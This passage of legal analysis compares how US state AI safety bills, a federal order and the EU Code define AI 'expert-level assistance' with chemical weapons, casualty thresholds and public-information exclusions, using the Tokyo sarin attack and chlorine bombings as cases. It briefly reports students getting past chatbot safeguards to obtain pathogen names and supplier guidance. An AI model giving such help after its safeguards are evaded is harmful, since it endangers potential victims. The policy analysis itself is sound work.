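An early version of SB 1047 also used a comparison. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, that version was concerned with a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to enable a harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The bill legislators passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced this with harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model.

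A person has to carry out a poisoning, so a chatbot does not cause one in any ordinary sense, and nearly every chemical case would have depended on whether the model "materially enabled" the harm. Enabling something means making it possible, or at least practicable, so a developer could argue that its model did not enable an attacker who would have succeeded without it.

SB 53's phrase, "materially contribute", is easier to satisfy than "materially enable". If three people push a car off a cliff when two could have managed it, all three have contributed to the wreck, but it would be odd to say that the third enabled it. SB 1047 uses both phrases in one sentence of its exclusion for other software, so its drafters presumably meant different things by them.

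The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also distinguishes the assistance a model provides from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, which must materially contribute to the deaths. The list is broad enough to include a model that thieves copied from a poorly guarded server, since storing it there would have contributed. Because the definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk", a developer may have to consider whether these activities could contribute to deaths well before anyone attempts an attack.

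The two California texts also differ on software used with a model, which matters in chemistry because specialized programs for designing molecules already exist. Suppose a general model only runs such a program for a user who could not have run it alone. SB 1047 excluded the resulting harm unless the model had materially contributed to the program's *ability* to cause or enable it, and a model that only runs a program arguably adds nothing to what the program can do. SB 53 excludes the harm unless the model materially contributed to the *harm* itself, and running the program for someone who needed the help could well be a material contribution.

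#### The human in between

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) borrowed "caused or materially enabled" from SB 1047 and added three conditions for harm that "an intervening human actor" inflicts. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. The person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities. The developer also had to have been able to prevent or mitigate the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

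Because a person almost always makes or releases a chemical weapon, these conditions would have applied to nearly every chemical case. The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* points out that they apply in addition to the "caused or materially enabled" requirement. The last condition favored careful developers most, because a company that had taken every reasonable precaution was not responsible even if its model had been essential to the attack.

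The amended act drops all three conditions and uses California's wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* keeps a provision from the earlier text that lets a large developer assert that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, but the act no longer sets out when that argument should succeed.

#### Copies that someone else has changed

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. The federal order covered this by including models that people could "easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks. SB 1047 counted harm from "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

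SB 53 does not mention derivatives. A copy without its safeguards is presumably still a frontier model, because it was trained with the same computing power, and the original developer's work would still have contributed to any harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, provides that the company that originally trained a model is not the "frontier developer" when an unaffiliated person creates a modified version. That wording may give the developer a better defense in Illinois, where it could argue that it is not responsible for advice from an altered copy.

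### From a capacity to an act

An earlier version of SB 53 defined the model's help by what the model could do, not what it did. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July 2025 analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes this version. It defined a "dangerous capability" as a foundation model's capacity to do any of four things, the first of which was to provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. A catastrophic risk had to arise from events "involving a dangerous capability".

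By September, legislators had made that term part of the definition of catastrophic risk, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final text kept the phrase about assistance but concerns an incident that involves a model "providing" it. A model with enough knowledge to guide someone through making a nerve agent would have had a dangerous capability under the July text, even if its safeguards reliably stopped it from doing so. The final text applies only if it is foreseeable that the model will actually give the help, so safeguards that work count in the developer's favor. The federal order, by contrast, covered a model whatever safeguards its developer had added.

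The change may matter less in practice than it seems. SB 53 still requires large frontier developers to explain how they assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so they still have to examine capacity first.

### "Expert-level assistance"

None of the state acts defines "expert-level", and the phrase has at least two possible meanings. It could mean advice as good as a human specialist would give, or advice at a level that only someone with training could use or would need.

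The readings lead to different results. If a model teaches a beginner, explaining every term and correcting every mistake, that is expert-level assistance on the quality reading, because a good specialist would teach a beginner the same way. On the recipient reading it probably is not, because an expert would have no use for it. If a model answers one narrow question that a working chemist could not, both readings cover the case, but the federal order's example does not, because it refers to non-experts.

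The quality reading is better because "expert-level" modifies "assistance" and the phrase does not mention a recipient. The legislative history also supports this reading. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that each capability in the definition would have required "expert-level knowledge" before frontier models existed. The committee was plainly worried that people without such knowledge could now get it from a model. A reading that left out the tutoring of beginners would exclude the case the committee had in mind.

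The quality reading leaves open what kind of expert a model has to match. A professor of organic chemistry may know nothing about weapons, and advice that would impress the professor might look naive to someone who had worked in a military program. The acts also set no standard of reliability. Human experts make occasional mistakes, so a model can presumably make some and still qualify, but a beginner may be unable to tell which answers are wrong. If one bad answer in ten is enough to ruin the attempt, it is hard to call the assistance expert-level, even if the other nine are good.

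#### What the evidence measures

Legislators had little evidence about how much general models help with chemical weapons. The committee's September analysis cites one experiment on the subject, published by Fabio Urbina and colleagues in 2022. They changed an AI system for drug design to favor toxic molecules, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new ones that might be deadlier than known agents. These were computer predictions, and the researchers did not make any of the molecules. The system was also too specialized to be a "foundation model" under SB 53. The experiment is evidence that AI can help design chemical agents, but it does not measure how much a chatbot would help a beginner make or release them.

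For biological weapons, the committee cited an exercise closer to the statutory language. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether several chatbots could help people without specialized training. In an hour, the students got around the safeguards and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with guidance on methods and suppliers. But no comparison group did the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added. Both experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and the models the acts now cover are far more capable.

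The legal tests also call for different experiments. To find out whether a model lowers a barrier for non-experts, researchers would need to compare two groups of beginners on a harmless substitute task, one with the model and one with ordinary internet access. To judge whether its assistance is expert-level, they could have specialists grade its advice against that of human experts. The EU Code's test of greater impact would require participants who already have training. A high score on a chemistry exam is some evidence that a model can give expert-level help, but weak evidence that a beginner could act on it.

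### Creation, release and the steps between

Someone planning a chemical attack has to choose an agent, make or obtain it, move it, pick a target and release it. The statutes and executive orders name different steps in this sequence. The table gives a plausible reading of each, though no court has confirmed any of these readings.

| Help with | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 and 2025 RAISE text | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU Code |
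|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing an agent or device | Named | Part of creation | Part of creation | Named |
| Making it | Named | Named | Named | Part of development |
| Obtaining a finished weapon | Named | Covered if it enables a later use | Doubtful | Named |
| Transporting it | Arguably part of use | Covered if it enables a later use | Doubtful, unless part of the release | Arguably distribution |
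| Choosing a target | Part of use | Part of use | Arguable, as planning the release | Part of use |
| Releasing it | Part of use | Part of use | Named | Named |

Like SB 53, SB 1047 and the 2025 New York text have only two verbs, but they cover help with earlier steps. They apply to harm that a model materially enables through the "use" of a weapon, and help with buying or moving a weapon can enable its use. Under SB 53, the model's assistance must be "in the creation or release" of the weapon, and a person who buys a finished weapon has not created it.

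Under the purpose reading of "chemical weapon", buying a toxic chemical in order to hurt people turns it into a weapon. A model that helps with the purchase has then arguably helped to create one, even though nobody has mixed or built anything. But the federal chemical weapons statute, from which the purpose reading draws much of its support, lists "produce" and "acquire" as separate acts, and a lawyer who relies on the statute's definition can hardly ignore that distinction.

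Help with choosing a target fits more easily, because comparing possible places for a release can fairly naturally be called helping with the release. Help with transport is a weaker case, because moving a container across a state is neither making nor releasing its contents, though the last stage of a journey might be part of the release.

"Release" is also narrower than "use" for some kinds of attack. It suits a gas that spreads through a station, but it suits poison in food or medicine less well, since nobody would normally say that a person who contaminated a batch of flour had released a weapon. It does not suit nuclear weapons at all, because people detonate them. Perhaps the drafters were thinking of pathogens, which escape and spread, and kept one pair of verbs for all four types of weapon.

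The difference may matter little when a model can help with every step, because a developer that finds its model gives expert-level help with making a weapon does not need to decide whether help with buying one also counts. It matters more when a developer restricts chemistry advice but still lets the model help with planning and purchasing.

### Information that is already public

SB 1047 excluded information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably have found elsewhere, while SB 53 excludes information that is already public in a "substantially similar form".

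SB 1047's exclusion was narrower in one respect because it referred to an ordinary person. An ordinary person might not reasonably be able to access the information in a specialist journal article that is behind a paywall and written in language only a chemist could follow. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person, so that article probably counts as public under it. But SB 53 adds the requirement about form, so its exclusion may not cover an answer whose facts are spread across forty articles, none of which resembles the answer.

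The texts also differ on whether other models count as public sources. SB 1047 disregarded only *covered* models, so information that anyone could get from a small, cheap model might have qualified as public. SB 53 disregards every foundation model. Otherwise, each new model's answers could become "public" information, and the exclusion would grow with every generation of models. The act does not settle whether an answer counts as public once a user posts it on a website, which is not a foundation model.

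The committee's September analysis lists the exclusion among the changes that legislators made to SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns after the committee had approved the bill. It also quotes the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, which advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk that models add to what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The 2025 New York text had no such exclusion, so a developer there whose model repeated public facts would have had to argue that the model had not materially enabled harm.

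#### How much of chemistry it removes

A developer can argue that this exclusion removes most chemical weapons knowledge from the acts' scope. Armies used chlorine and mustard gas in the First World War, chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and scientists, historians and governments have written about these best-known agents ever since. Models learn largely from published text, so much of what they can tell a user about these agents is already published. It would be hard to justify a law that treated a chatbot's repeating a fact as a catastrophic risk if the same fact in a library book was considered harmless.

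The facts are admittedly public, so the reply depends on the word "form". Someone stuck halfway through a difficult task needs to know which of forty articles applies, which contains an error and why the last attempt failed. No publication answers questions about one user's own equipment and mistakes. The committee draws a similar contrast in a biological example, in which a search engine may point someone to information but a frontier model can combine it and guide the user.

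The exclusion applies to "information", so developers could also argue that it covers an answer assembled entirely from public facts, because such an answer contains no information that is not public. If a court accepted this, the clause that the exclusion limits would cover very little, because almost any expert advice can be broken down into published facts. But if the exclusion covered only near-copies of published texts, it would have almost no effect, since models seldom repeat a source word for word.

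The boundary probably lies between summarizing literature and troubleshooting. A literature summary often has a close published counterpart, such as a review article, so the developer's argument is strong there. The reply is much stronger for troubleshooting. Selection is the hardest case, because a model that picks the one workable approach out of twenty published ones has added judgment to public information.

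Models that act for their users raise another difficulty for developers. SB 53 excludes "information that a frontier model outputs", but this exclusion does not obviously cover a model that places orders or operates laboratory equipment. A developer might argue that filling in an order form is not expert-level assistance.

The early version of SB 1047 used a simpler test. It compared how difficult the whole harm would be to cause with and without the model, so nobody had to sort answers into public and private facts. A plan made up entirely of public facts can still be far more difficult to carry out without a model to organize it. Legislators abandoned this test, but it seems to measure marginal risk better than either exclusion does.

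### One plan, two kinds of help

Suppose a science graduate with some laboratory experience but no knowledge of weapons plans to release a nerve agent in a crowded building. Everyone agrees that the agent is a chemical weapon, and the plan could hurt enough people to meet any of the casualty thresholds. In one case, a frontier model gives the graduate an accurate summary of the published literature. In the other, the graduate describes failed attempts over several weeks, and the model diagnoses each failure and advises what to change.

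Under the federal order, the summary would probably not have lowered the barrier substantially if the graduate could have found and understood the same material alone. The tailored advice would have lowered it substantially, because it replaces the experienced colleague that a non-expert lacks. The order's test applied to models rather than conversations, so each exchange would only be evidence of what the model could do.

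SB 1047, which was vetoed, might have covered the summary if it materially enabled the attack. The developer would then have needed the public-information exclusion, which depended on whether an ordinary person could reasonably have reached the underlying sources. An ordinary person might not have been able to reach technical journals. SB 53, its supposedly more precise successor, probably excludes the same summary, because a review article may already present the information in substantially similar form, even if few people could read it.

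Both California texts cover the tailored advice. Under SB 1047, the advice materially enabled the attack, and an ordinary person could not have looked up the diagnosis. Under SB 53, the advice is expert-level if that term refers to its quality, it helps create a weapon, and nothing similar is available elsewhere. The same analysis applies to the amended New York act and to SB 315.

Under the 2025 New York text, the summary would most likely not have counted as a "substantial factor", since the graduate could have done without it. The tailored advice would have counted as one but might have failed the last test. If the graduate had disguised every question as an ordinary laboratory problem, the developer could have argued that no reasonable safety protocol would have caught the questions.

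A signatory of the EU Code would include both kinds of help in its assessment but give the tailored advice much more weight. It would also have to consider a user who needed no help making the agent but wanted to increase the number of victims.

SB 53's "expert-level" requirement can exclude help that was decisive. If the graduate's attempts had instead kept failing because of a simple arithmetic slip, and the model had corrected it, that help would have been decisive and so would have materially enabled the harm under SB 1047. But it would not, on its own, be expert-level assistance under SB 53, because a schoolteacher could have given it.

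## How many people must be hurt, or how much property lost

A model can give expert-level help with what is clearly a chemical weapon and still fall outside the state acts, because each act also requires large-scale harm or the risk of it. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, probably the best-known chemical attack by terrorists, killed far fewer than 50 people. Whether a similar attack would count depends on how badly survivors must be hurt, which none of the acts defines.

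### Tests with and without numbers

Executive Order 14110 had no number, so officials would have had to decide which risks were "serious".

The EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage for systemic risk either. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health and safety. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on the model. So the spread of the risk arguably matters more than the size of any one attack. A way of poisoning twenty people at a time might qualify if anyone could get the instructions from a widely used model. One death can be enough, however, to meet the Act's separate definition of a "serious incident".

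SB 1047 required "mass casualties" but did not define the term. Emergency doctors use it for an event that produces more patients than local services can handle, so forty poisoned people might be mass casualties in a small town but not in Los Angeles. In the bill that the California Legislature passed, $500 million in damage could substitute for mass casualties in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and in crimes by a model acting with limited oversight, but the weapons clause had no such alternative. If a chemical attack had closed a port for a year but hurt only a few people, a lawyer would have had to rely on the bill's catch-all clause about grave harms of comparable severity.

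New York's 2025 text replaced the phrase with a threshold of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". Two Illinois bills use nearly the same numbers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* sets the number of people at 100 or more, and the other bill sets it at more than 100. But Illinois's SB 315 and New York's amended act both adopted California's figure of more than 50.

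### From 100 people to 50

SB 53 also started with a threshold of more than 100 people harmed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. The committee approved of this "high threshold" because it would capture "only the most dire situations", but the amendments at the end of the analysis change 100 to 50.

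The committee gave no reason for halving the casualty threshold, though it explained several other amendments at length, including a revenue test and independent audits. The new number appears only in the marked-up text, under a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", though the change is substantive.

Most of the later changes weakened the bill. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the bill was strongest in July, left the Assembly Committee on Appropriations on August 29 with an amendment that weakened it, and was weaker still by September 5. The figure of 50 stayed in the bill, and the committee's September analysis repeats it, again without explanation. The figure may have been part of a bargain, but this is a guess.

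Both analyses also begin by loosely summarizing the threshold as a number of "deaths", which leaves out the injured. That matters a great deal for nerve agents, because injured survivors can outnumber the dead many times.

### Which injuries are serious

Lawyers could borrow a definition of "serious injury" from other state laws, but those definitions differ. California's Labor Code treats a workplace injury as serious if it requires inpatient hospital care for more than observation or tests. New York's Penal Law is stricter, requiring a "serious physical injury" to create a substantial risk of death or cause lasting harm, such as protracted impairment of health. For car accidents, New York's Insurance Law includes as a "serious injury" any broken bone and any injury that prevents nearly all of a person's usual activities for 90 of the following 180 days.

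Psychological injuries might also count under the amended RAISE Act, judging by its wording. The act uses "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk but "serious *physical* injury" in a clause on urgent reports. Courts often presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words. On that reading, severe and lasting trauma could be a serious injury, which would add many victims to the count after a terrorist attack. The presumption is weak here, though, because the text came together from several drafts and nothing suggests that anyone chose between the two phrases with care.

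### The Tokyo subway attack

On March 20, 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five trains during the morning rush. The original death toll was twelve, and it later rose to fourteen. The most recent victim, a woman who had lived with severe brain damage for 25 years, died in 2020.

About 5,500 people went to hospitals that day. *Ataxia*, a study of chemical and biological terrorism (Smithson and Levy, 2000), lists 17 critical cases, 37 severe cases and 984 moderate ones, many of them with vision problems. Most of the others had little or no poisoning. The table applies the two statutory numbers to those figures and the original death toll. It gives ranges because the critical cases may include people who later died.

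| Who counts | People | More than 50 (current state acts) | 100 or more (2025 New York text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dead | 12 | No | No |
| The dead and critical cases | 17 to 29 | No | No |
| The dead, critical and severe cases | 54 to 66 | Yes | No |
| The dead and all cases from moderate up | 1,038 to 1,050 | Yes | Yes |

If "serious" means roughly what the doctors meant by "severe", the attack meets the current threshold of 50 but not New York's old threshold of 100. It could exceed the current threshold by as few as four people. Doctors at many hospitals sorted these patients in an emergency, for medical reasons, and a few different judgments would have changed the legal result.

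The number of people counted as hurt depends heavily on the standard used. *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway* (Ohbu et al., 1997) reports that St. Luke's International Hospital saw 641 patients on the day of the attack. Five arrived in cardiopulmonary or respiratory arrest, of whom two died and three recovered completely. The hospital admitted another 106 people with mild to moderate symptoms and sent the rest home after six hours of observation.

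If hospital admission makes an injury serious, St. Luke's alone had 111 serious injuries, enough to meet even the threshold in the 2025 New York text. A standard that required lasting physical harm would exclude most of these patients, including the three who recovered from arrest, because physical symptoms generally disappeared within weeks, though psychological problems lasted longer.

The most sensible reading is probably that an injury is serious if it endangered the person's life or required substantial hospital treatment. An injury that stops someone's breathing is serious even if doctors save the person. This reading would include the critical and severe cases and some of the moderate ones, so an attack like the one in Tokyo would meet the current threshold.

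The exact number of serious injuries matters less before an attack than after one. The state acts define a catastrophic *risk*, and a developer can foresee that releasing a nerve agent on crowded trains might seriously injure more than 50 people. It does not need to know how doctors would classify the survivors. After an attack, it may need those classifications to decide whether a catastrophic risk has materialized.

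### Matsumoto and Salisbury

Aum Shinrikyo had already used sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, in central Japan, on June 27, 1994. *Sarin Poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita et al., 1995) reports that the attack poisoned about 600 residents and rescuers, that 58 people were admitted to hospitals and that seven died. The attack meets the current threshold only if nearly every admission counts as a serious injury, and it would meet the old threshold of 100 only if injuries that didn't require admission also counted. Under SB 1047, which was vetoed, a court could have counted hundreds of poisoned people as "mass casualties" without sorting them by severity, so the bill might have covered an attack that its successors do not.

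The attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was much smaller. A Novichok nerve agent left the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and the police officer Nick Bailey seriously ill, but all three survived. At the end of June, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley fell ill in nearby Amesbury after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and Sturgess died in July. In total, one person died and four were seriously injured, about a tenth of the number the state acts require.

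Most people would call the Salisbury poisoning a chemical weapons attack, but if a model had helped with it, the acts would apply only if the foreseeable harm was much greater than the actual harm. It arguably was, since counsel to the British public inquiry said in 2024 that the bottle had contained enough poison to kill thousands of people. A developer would answer that the attackers were trying to kill one man, but leaving such a bottle where anyone could find it endangered many others.

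### One incident or several

Under the current state acts, the deaths and injuries must come from "a single incident". In July 2025, SB 53 covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but legislators had removed the last two terms by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of the legislature's earlier bill, describes a draft that counted cyberattack damage over "multiple related incidents" and had no incident limit in its weapons clause.

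A court would probably treat the Tokyo attack as one incident, because one group carried it out in one morning and the city faced one emergency. But a developer could argue that the releases on five trains were five incidents within a single scheme, and that California's legislators deliberately removed schemes from the bill. If the 54 to 66 dead and badly injured were divided among the five trains, each incident would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

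Insurance disputes show that such arguments can succeed. After September 11, 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought over whether the two plane crashes were one "occurrence" or two. In 2004, juries reached different answers under different policy wordings.

Attacks further apart are harder to combine. The Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks involved the same cult and agent, and might have counted together as a course of conduct under the July text, but they were nine months apart. The Salisbury case is less clear because, although the poisonings there and in Amesbury were almost four months apart, British investigators traced both to the same operation.

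The harm must arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model" that provides expert-level assistance. If the incident is the model's assistance rather than the attack, two attacks that depended on the same assistance could arise from one incident, which would avoid the problem. This reading fits the grammar reasonably well, but most people would not call weeks of conversation with a chatbot an incident.

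### What counts toward a billion dollars

The property test could matter for an attack that hurts few people but contaminates something valuable. British authorities spent almost a year cleaning up sites in and around Salisbury. It is unclear whether the cost of such a cleanup counts as "damage to, or loss of, property".

The best argument that cleanup costs count as property damage under SB 53 is that a building nobody can safely enter is damaged, and the cost of making it usable again is an ordinary measure of how badly. In a 1990 insurance case, *AIU Insurance Co. v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court accepted that the cost of cleaning up hazardous waste could be damages "because of" property damage. A developer could reply that this insurance wording is looser than SB 53's, and that a city that pays for cleaning has bought a service and lost no property. That reply is weak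 for work on contaminated buildings, but much stronger for police overtime or for closing streets that turn out to be clean.

Cleanup costs alone would rarely reach the $1 billion threshold. In *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks*, Schmitt and Zacchia (2012) estimate that decontamination after the 2001 attacks in the United States cost about $320 million. Reaching the threshold would probably require destroyed property or wider economic losses.

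Another change to SB 53 affects which of those wider losses count. The July amendments replaced "rights in money or property" with "property", but they also defined property as "tangible or intangible". Shares in a company are intangible property, so a stock market fall after an attack might have met the test by itself. By September legislators had excluded "loss of value of equity", so a fall in a railway company's share price after a gas attack would not count. New York's amended act has the same exclusion. The exclusion covers only equity, which suggests that other intangible losses, such as the loss of a valuable license, still count. It remains unsettled whether lost sales are a loss of "property" at all.

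### A risk without a probability

Even when the casualty and dollar thresholds are clear, a developer still has to decide how likely the harm must be. The state acts require a "foreseeable and material risk" but don't specify a probability. One of the other bills before the Illinois General Assembly uses "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which sounds easier to meet but doesn't specify a probability either.

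American securities law offers one way to read "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, a small chance of a very large attack could be a material risk. But the acts apply a fixed casualty threshold first, which produces odd results. Suppose one model creates a 90 percent chance of an attack that seriously injures 40 people, and another creates a 1 percent chance of one that injures 1,000. The expected number of injuries is 36 for the first model and 10 for the second, but only the second can pose a catastrophic risk under the acts.

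The answer also depends on whether the developer considers one user or all of them. If each of a model's 100 million users independently has a one in 100 million chance of causing such an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63 percent. The definition concerns the developer's deployment of the model, so the chance across all users is the better figure. Nobody can measure either probability with much confidence.

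Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the definition of catastrophic risk lacked "clear and objective thresholds" in a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote. The complaint is unfair about casualties and dollar losses, for which the definition gives numbers, but reasonable about probability.

### Whether the threshold is too high

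Supporters of a high threshold want developers to concentrate on the worst dangers. In its 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended SB 1047 by saying it would prohibit the use of models only in "extreme cases". The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the later SB 53, and its allies praised that bill as a "low-burden" system for managing "the most severe risks". Chamber of Progress thought SB 53 still went too far and that companies would spend their time on hypothetical disasters.

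A high casualty threshold also limits the effect of defining "chemical weapon" by purpose, because a developer need not plan for every family poisoning that a chatbot could contribute to.

The main drawback of high harm thresholds is that governments learn less from small attacks and near misses. Suppose the police arrest two people who made a nerve agent with a model's expert-level help but did not release it. Under the California and New York acts, this is probably not a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report, because no harm has resulted and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, since its definition covered events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm.

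The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 favored learning from near misses. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group noted in its report that incident reporting in other fields brings in information about them. The July amendments to SB 53 would have required a report the first time a model reached a danger threshold set by its developer. Legislators removed that requirement by September and limited some other reporting categories to events that cause harm. In the letters included in the committee's September analysis, no one asked for a lower casualty number, so the dispute was mostly about what companies had to disclose.

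How high the threshold should be depends partly on its legal consequences. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 text, explains that the text prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. There is a good case for limiting such a ban to very large harms. The case for a high threshold is weaker for laws that mainly require companies to plan and disclose, as the current state acts do. It is weakest for incident reports, where reporting a foiled plot or an attack the size of Salisbury could warn officials with little burden on the developer.

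## Whether toxic industrial chemicals are covered

Waterworks use chlorine and fertilizer makers use ammonia, and both chemicals travel by the ton through ordinary towns. Safety specialists call poisons like these, which industry makes or stores in bulk, toxic industrial chemicals. They matter for AI laws because an attacker who gets hold of one does not have to make a poison at all. (Ammonium nitrate, another bulk chemical, does its damage mainly by exploding, so it raises a different question.)

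The current state acts cover only the creation or release of a chemical weapon, so whether they cover a toxic industrial chemical depends largely on how it was released. An attacker might take chlorine and build it into a bomb, or break open a tank on site. A tank might also leak by accident. All of these are releases, but not necessarily of a chemical weapon. The EU Code is broader because it also mentions materials and accidents.

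### Chlorine bombs in Syria and Iraq

On October 1, 2016, during fighting north of Hama, Syria, at least one cylinder of chlorine fell near a hospital in the town of Kafr Zeita. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which determines whether a chemical weapon was used but not who used it, obtained an ordinary industrial cylinder engraved "CL2" from the site. OPCW (2022) reported reasonable grounds to believe that the cylinder "was used as a weapon", and noted that the mission had already found that chlorine, sulfur mustard and sarin were used as chemical weapons elsewhere in Syria.

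A second OPCW team then investigated who was responsible. It reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder. The chlorine injured 35 people the team could name and affected dozens more, according to OPCW (2026). The team is not a court and cannot rule that a country broke the Convention. But its mandate covers only the use of chemical weapons, so it investigated on the assumption that chlorine from a commercial cylinder could be one.

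The cylinder itself was probably not a chemical weapon, because Article II requires a specifically designed device and industrial gas cylinders are "intended for multiple uses", according to a correction to the report, OPCW (2026). But the chlorine counts as one even without the cylinder, and OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* confirms that chlorine, an unscheduled chemical, has been used as a chemical weapon.

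A bomb from a military helicopter is a weapon even in the dictionary sense, which requires something like combat. The attacks in Iraq a decade earlier are closer to what AI legislators worry about, because the attackers were insurgents without a state's laboratories. American officials counted at least 15 chlorine attacks there between October 2006 and June 2007. *General Discusses Chlorine Bombs, Helicopter Shoot-downs* (Garamone, 2007) reported that insurgents blew up a chlorine tanker in Baghdad on February 20, 2007, killing at least two people and wounding more than 30. Several bombings in Anbar province the next month wounded or sickened more than 350 people, according to *Secretary-General condemns terrorist chlorine bombings in Iraq* (UN News, 2007).

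The OPCW's director-general, Rogelio Pfirter, treated the chlorine attacks in Iraq as breaches of the ban on chemical weapons. In *OPCW Director-General Condemns the Chlorine Attacks in Iraq*, Pfirter (2007) cited the wide support for "the global ban on such weapons". In March, he and a British minister agreed that the bombings violated international norms against using "toxic chemicals as weapons" (OPCW, 2007). Iraq had not yet joined the Convention, which may be why they cited norms rather than a treaty violation.

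Both readings of the state acts cover a chlorine bomb. On the purpose reading, the chlorine became a weapon when the bombers took it intending to hurt people. On the ordinary-meaning reading, the bomb qualifies because they built it as a device for mass attack. Helping them build it would count as helping with "creation", even though a factory made the chlorine.

A developer would have a stronger case arguing that its model did not give expert-level assistance than arguing that industrial chemicals are not a chemical weapon. The Iraqi bombings were crude, and a model that only repeated what the bombers already knew would not have given them such assistance. The state acts might therefore not cover an attack with industrial chemicals that was simple enough to carry out without expert help. They would apply if a model gave specialist advice that turned a crude plan into one likely to injure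 hundreds.

How people were hurt matters less, because the acts count every death and serious injury from an incident. If the device is a chemical weapon, that includes those caused by the blast. The Anbar figure of 350 casualties combines people wounded by the blasts with people made ill by the gas, but they came from several bombings, so they would not necessarily belong to a single incident.

The EU Code covers a chlorine bomb whether or not the bomb counts as a "weapon". Samwald and colleagues define the category in terms of "attacks", and their examples include acquiring and releasing "related weapons or materials". Chlorine collected for an attack is at least a related material. The Code's test of increased impact also suits these attacks better than its test of lower barriers, because the barriers to a crude chlorine attack are already fairly low.

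### Deliberate releases from plants and tankers

An attacker can release a toxic industrial chemical by breaking open its storage tank, without making the chemical and perhaps without ever possessing it. On March 21, 2022, Russian rocket artillery hit the ammonia department of the Sumykhimprom plant in the Ukrainian city of Sumy, releasing 67 tons of ammonia. According to UNN's *Shelling of a chemical plant in Sumy*, Ukrainian prosecutors accused the Russian military of trying to intimidate civilians and said there was no military facility nearby.

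Commentators disagree about whether attacking a chemical plant with rockets counts as using a chemical weapon under the Convention. Kyiv Post's *Russia's Expanding Chemical War Against Ukraine* calls the blowing up of an ammonia pipeline near Pokrovsk chemical warfare, arguing that Russia meant the toxic cloud to disable Ukrainian defenders. *Israel-Iran Tensions Expose a Blind Spot in Global Chemical Nonproliferation*, from the Islamabad think tank CISS, objects that the Convention's focus on intent leaves some attackers outside its prohibition. A commander can bomb an energy facility knowing that poisonous gas will escape and still not violate the Convention if releasing the gas was not the purpose, though other laws of war may still apply.

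Under the purpose reading, the state acts have this problem too. A saboteur who opens a chlorine tanker because the gas will reach a crowd has the purpose of poisoning people. It is much harder to say that anyone meant the chlorine as a weapon if the saboteur wants to ruin the company and merely expects the gas to reach the crowd.

The Convention also does not say whose purpose counts. Someone who opens the tanker's valve to gas the neighbors is using the chlorine for that purpose, whoever owns it and whether or not they drive the tanker away first. A developer could argue that the chlorine never became a weapon because its owner meant it for a waterworks, but that argument is weak.

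Ordinary English is less helpful here than it was for the bombs. People would probably call releasing a tanker's gas into a crowd a chemical attack, but might well describe rockets hitting a factory as an attack on a chemical plant. In Bond, the Supreme Court treated the circumstances as part of the meaning of "chemical weapon", so a court could distinguish these cases even if the same gas escaped in both.

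#### California's Penal Code

Section 11417 of California's Penal Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines "weapon of mass destruction" for the state's law on terrorism with such weapons. The definition includes "chemical warfare agents" and, separately, "the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon".

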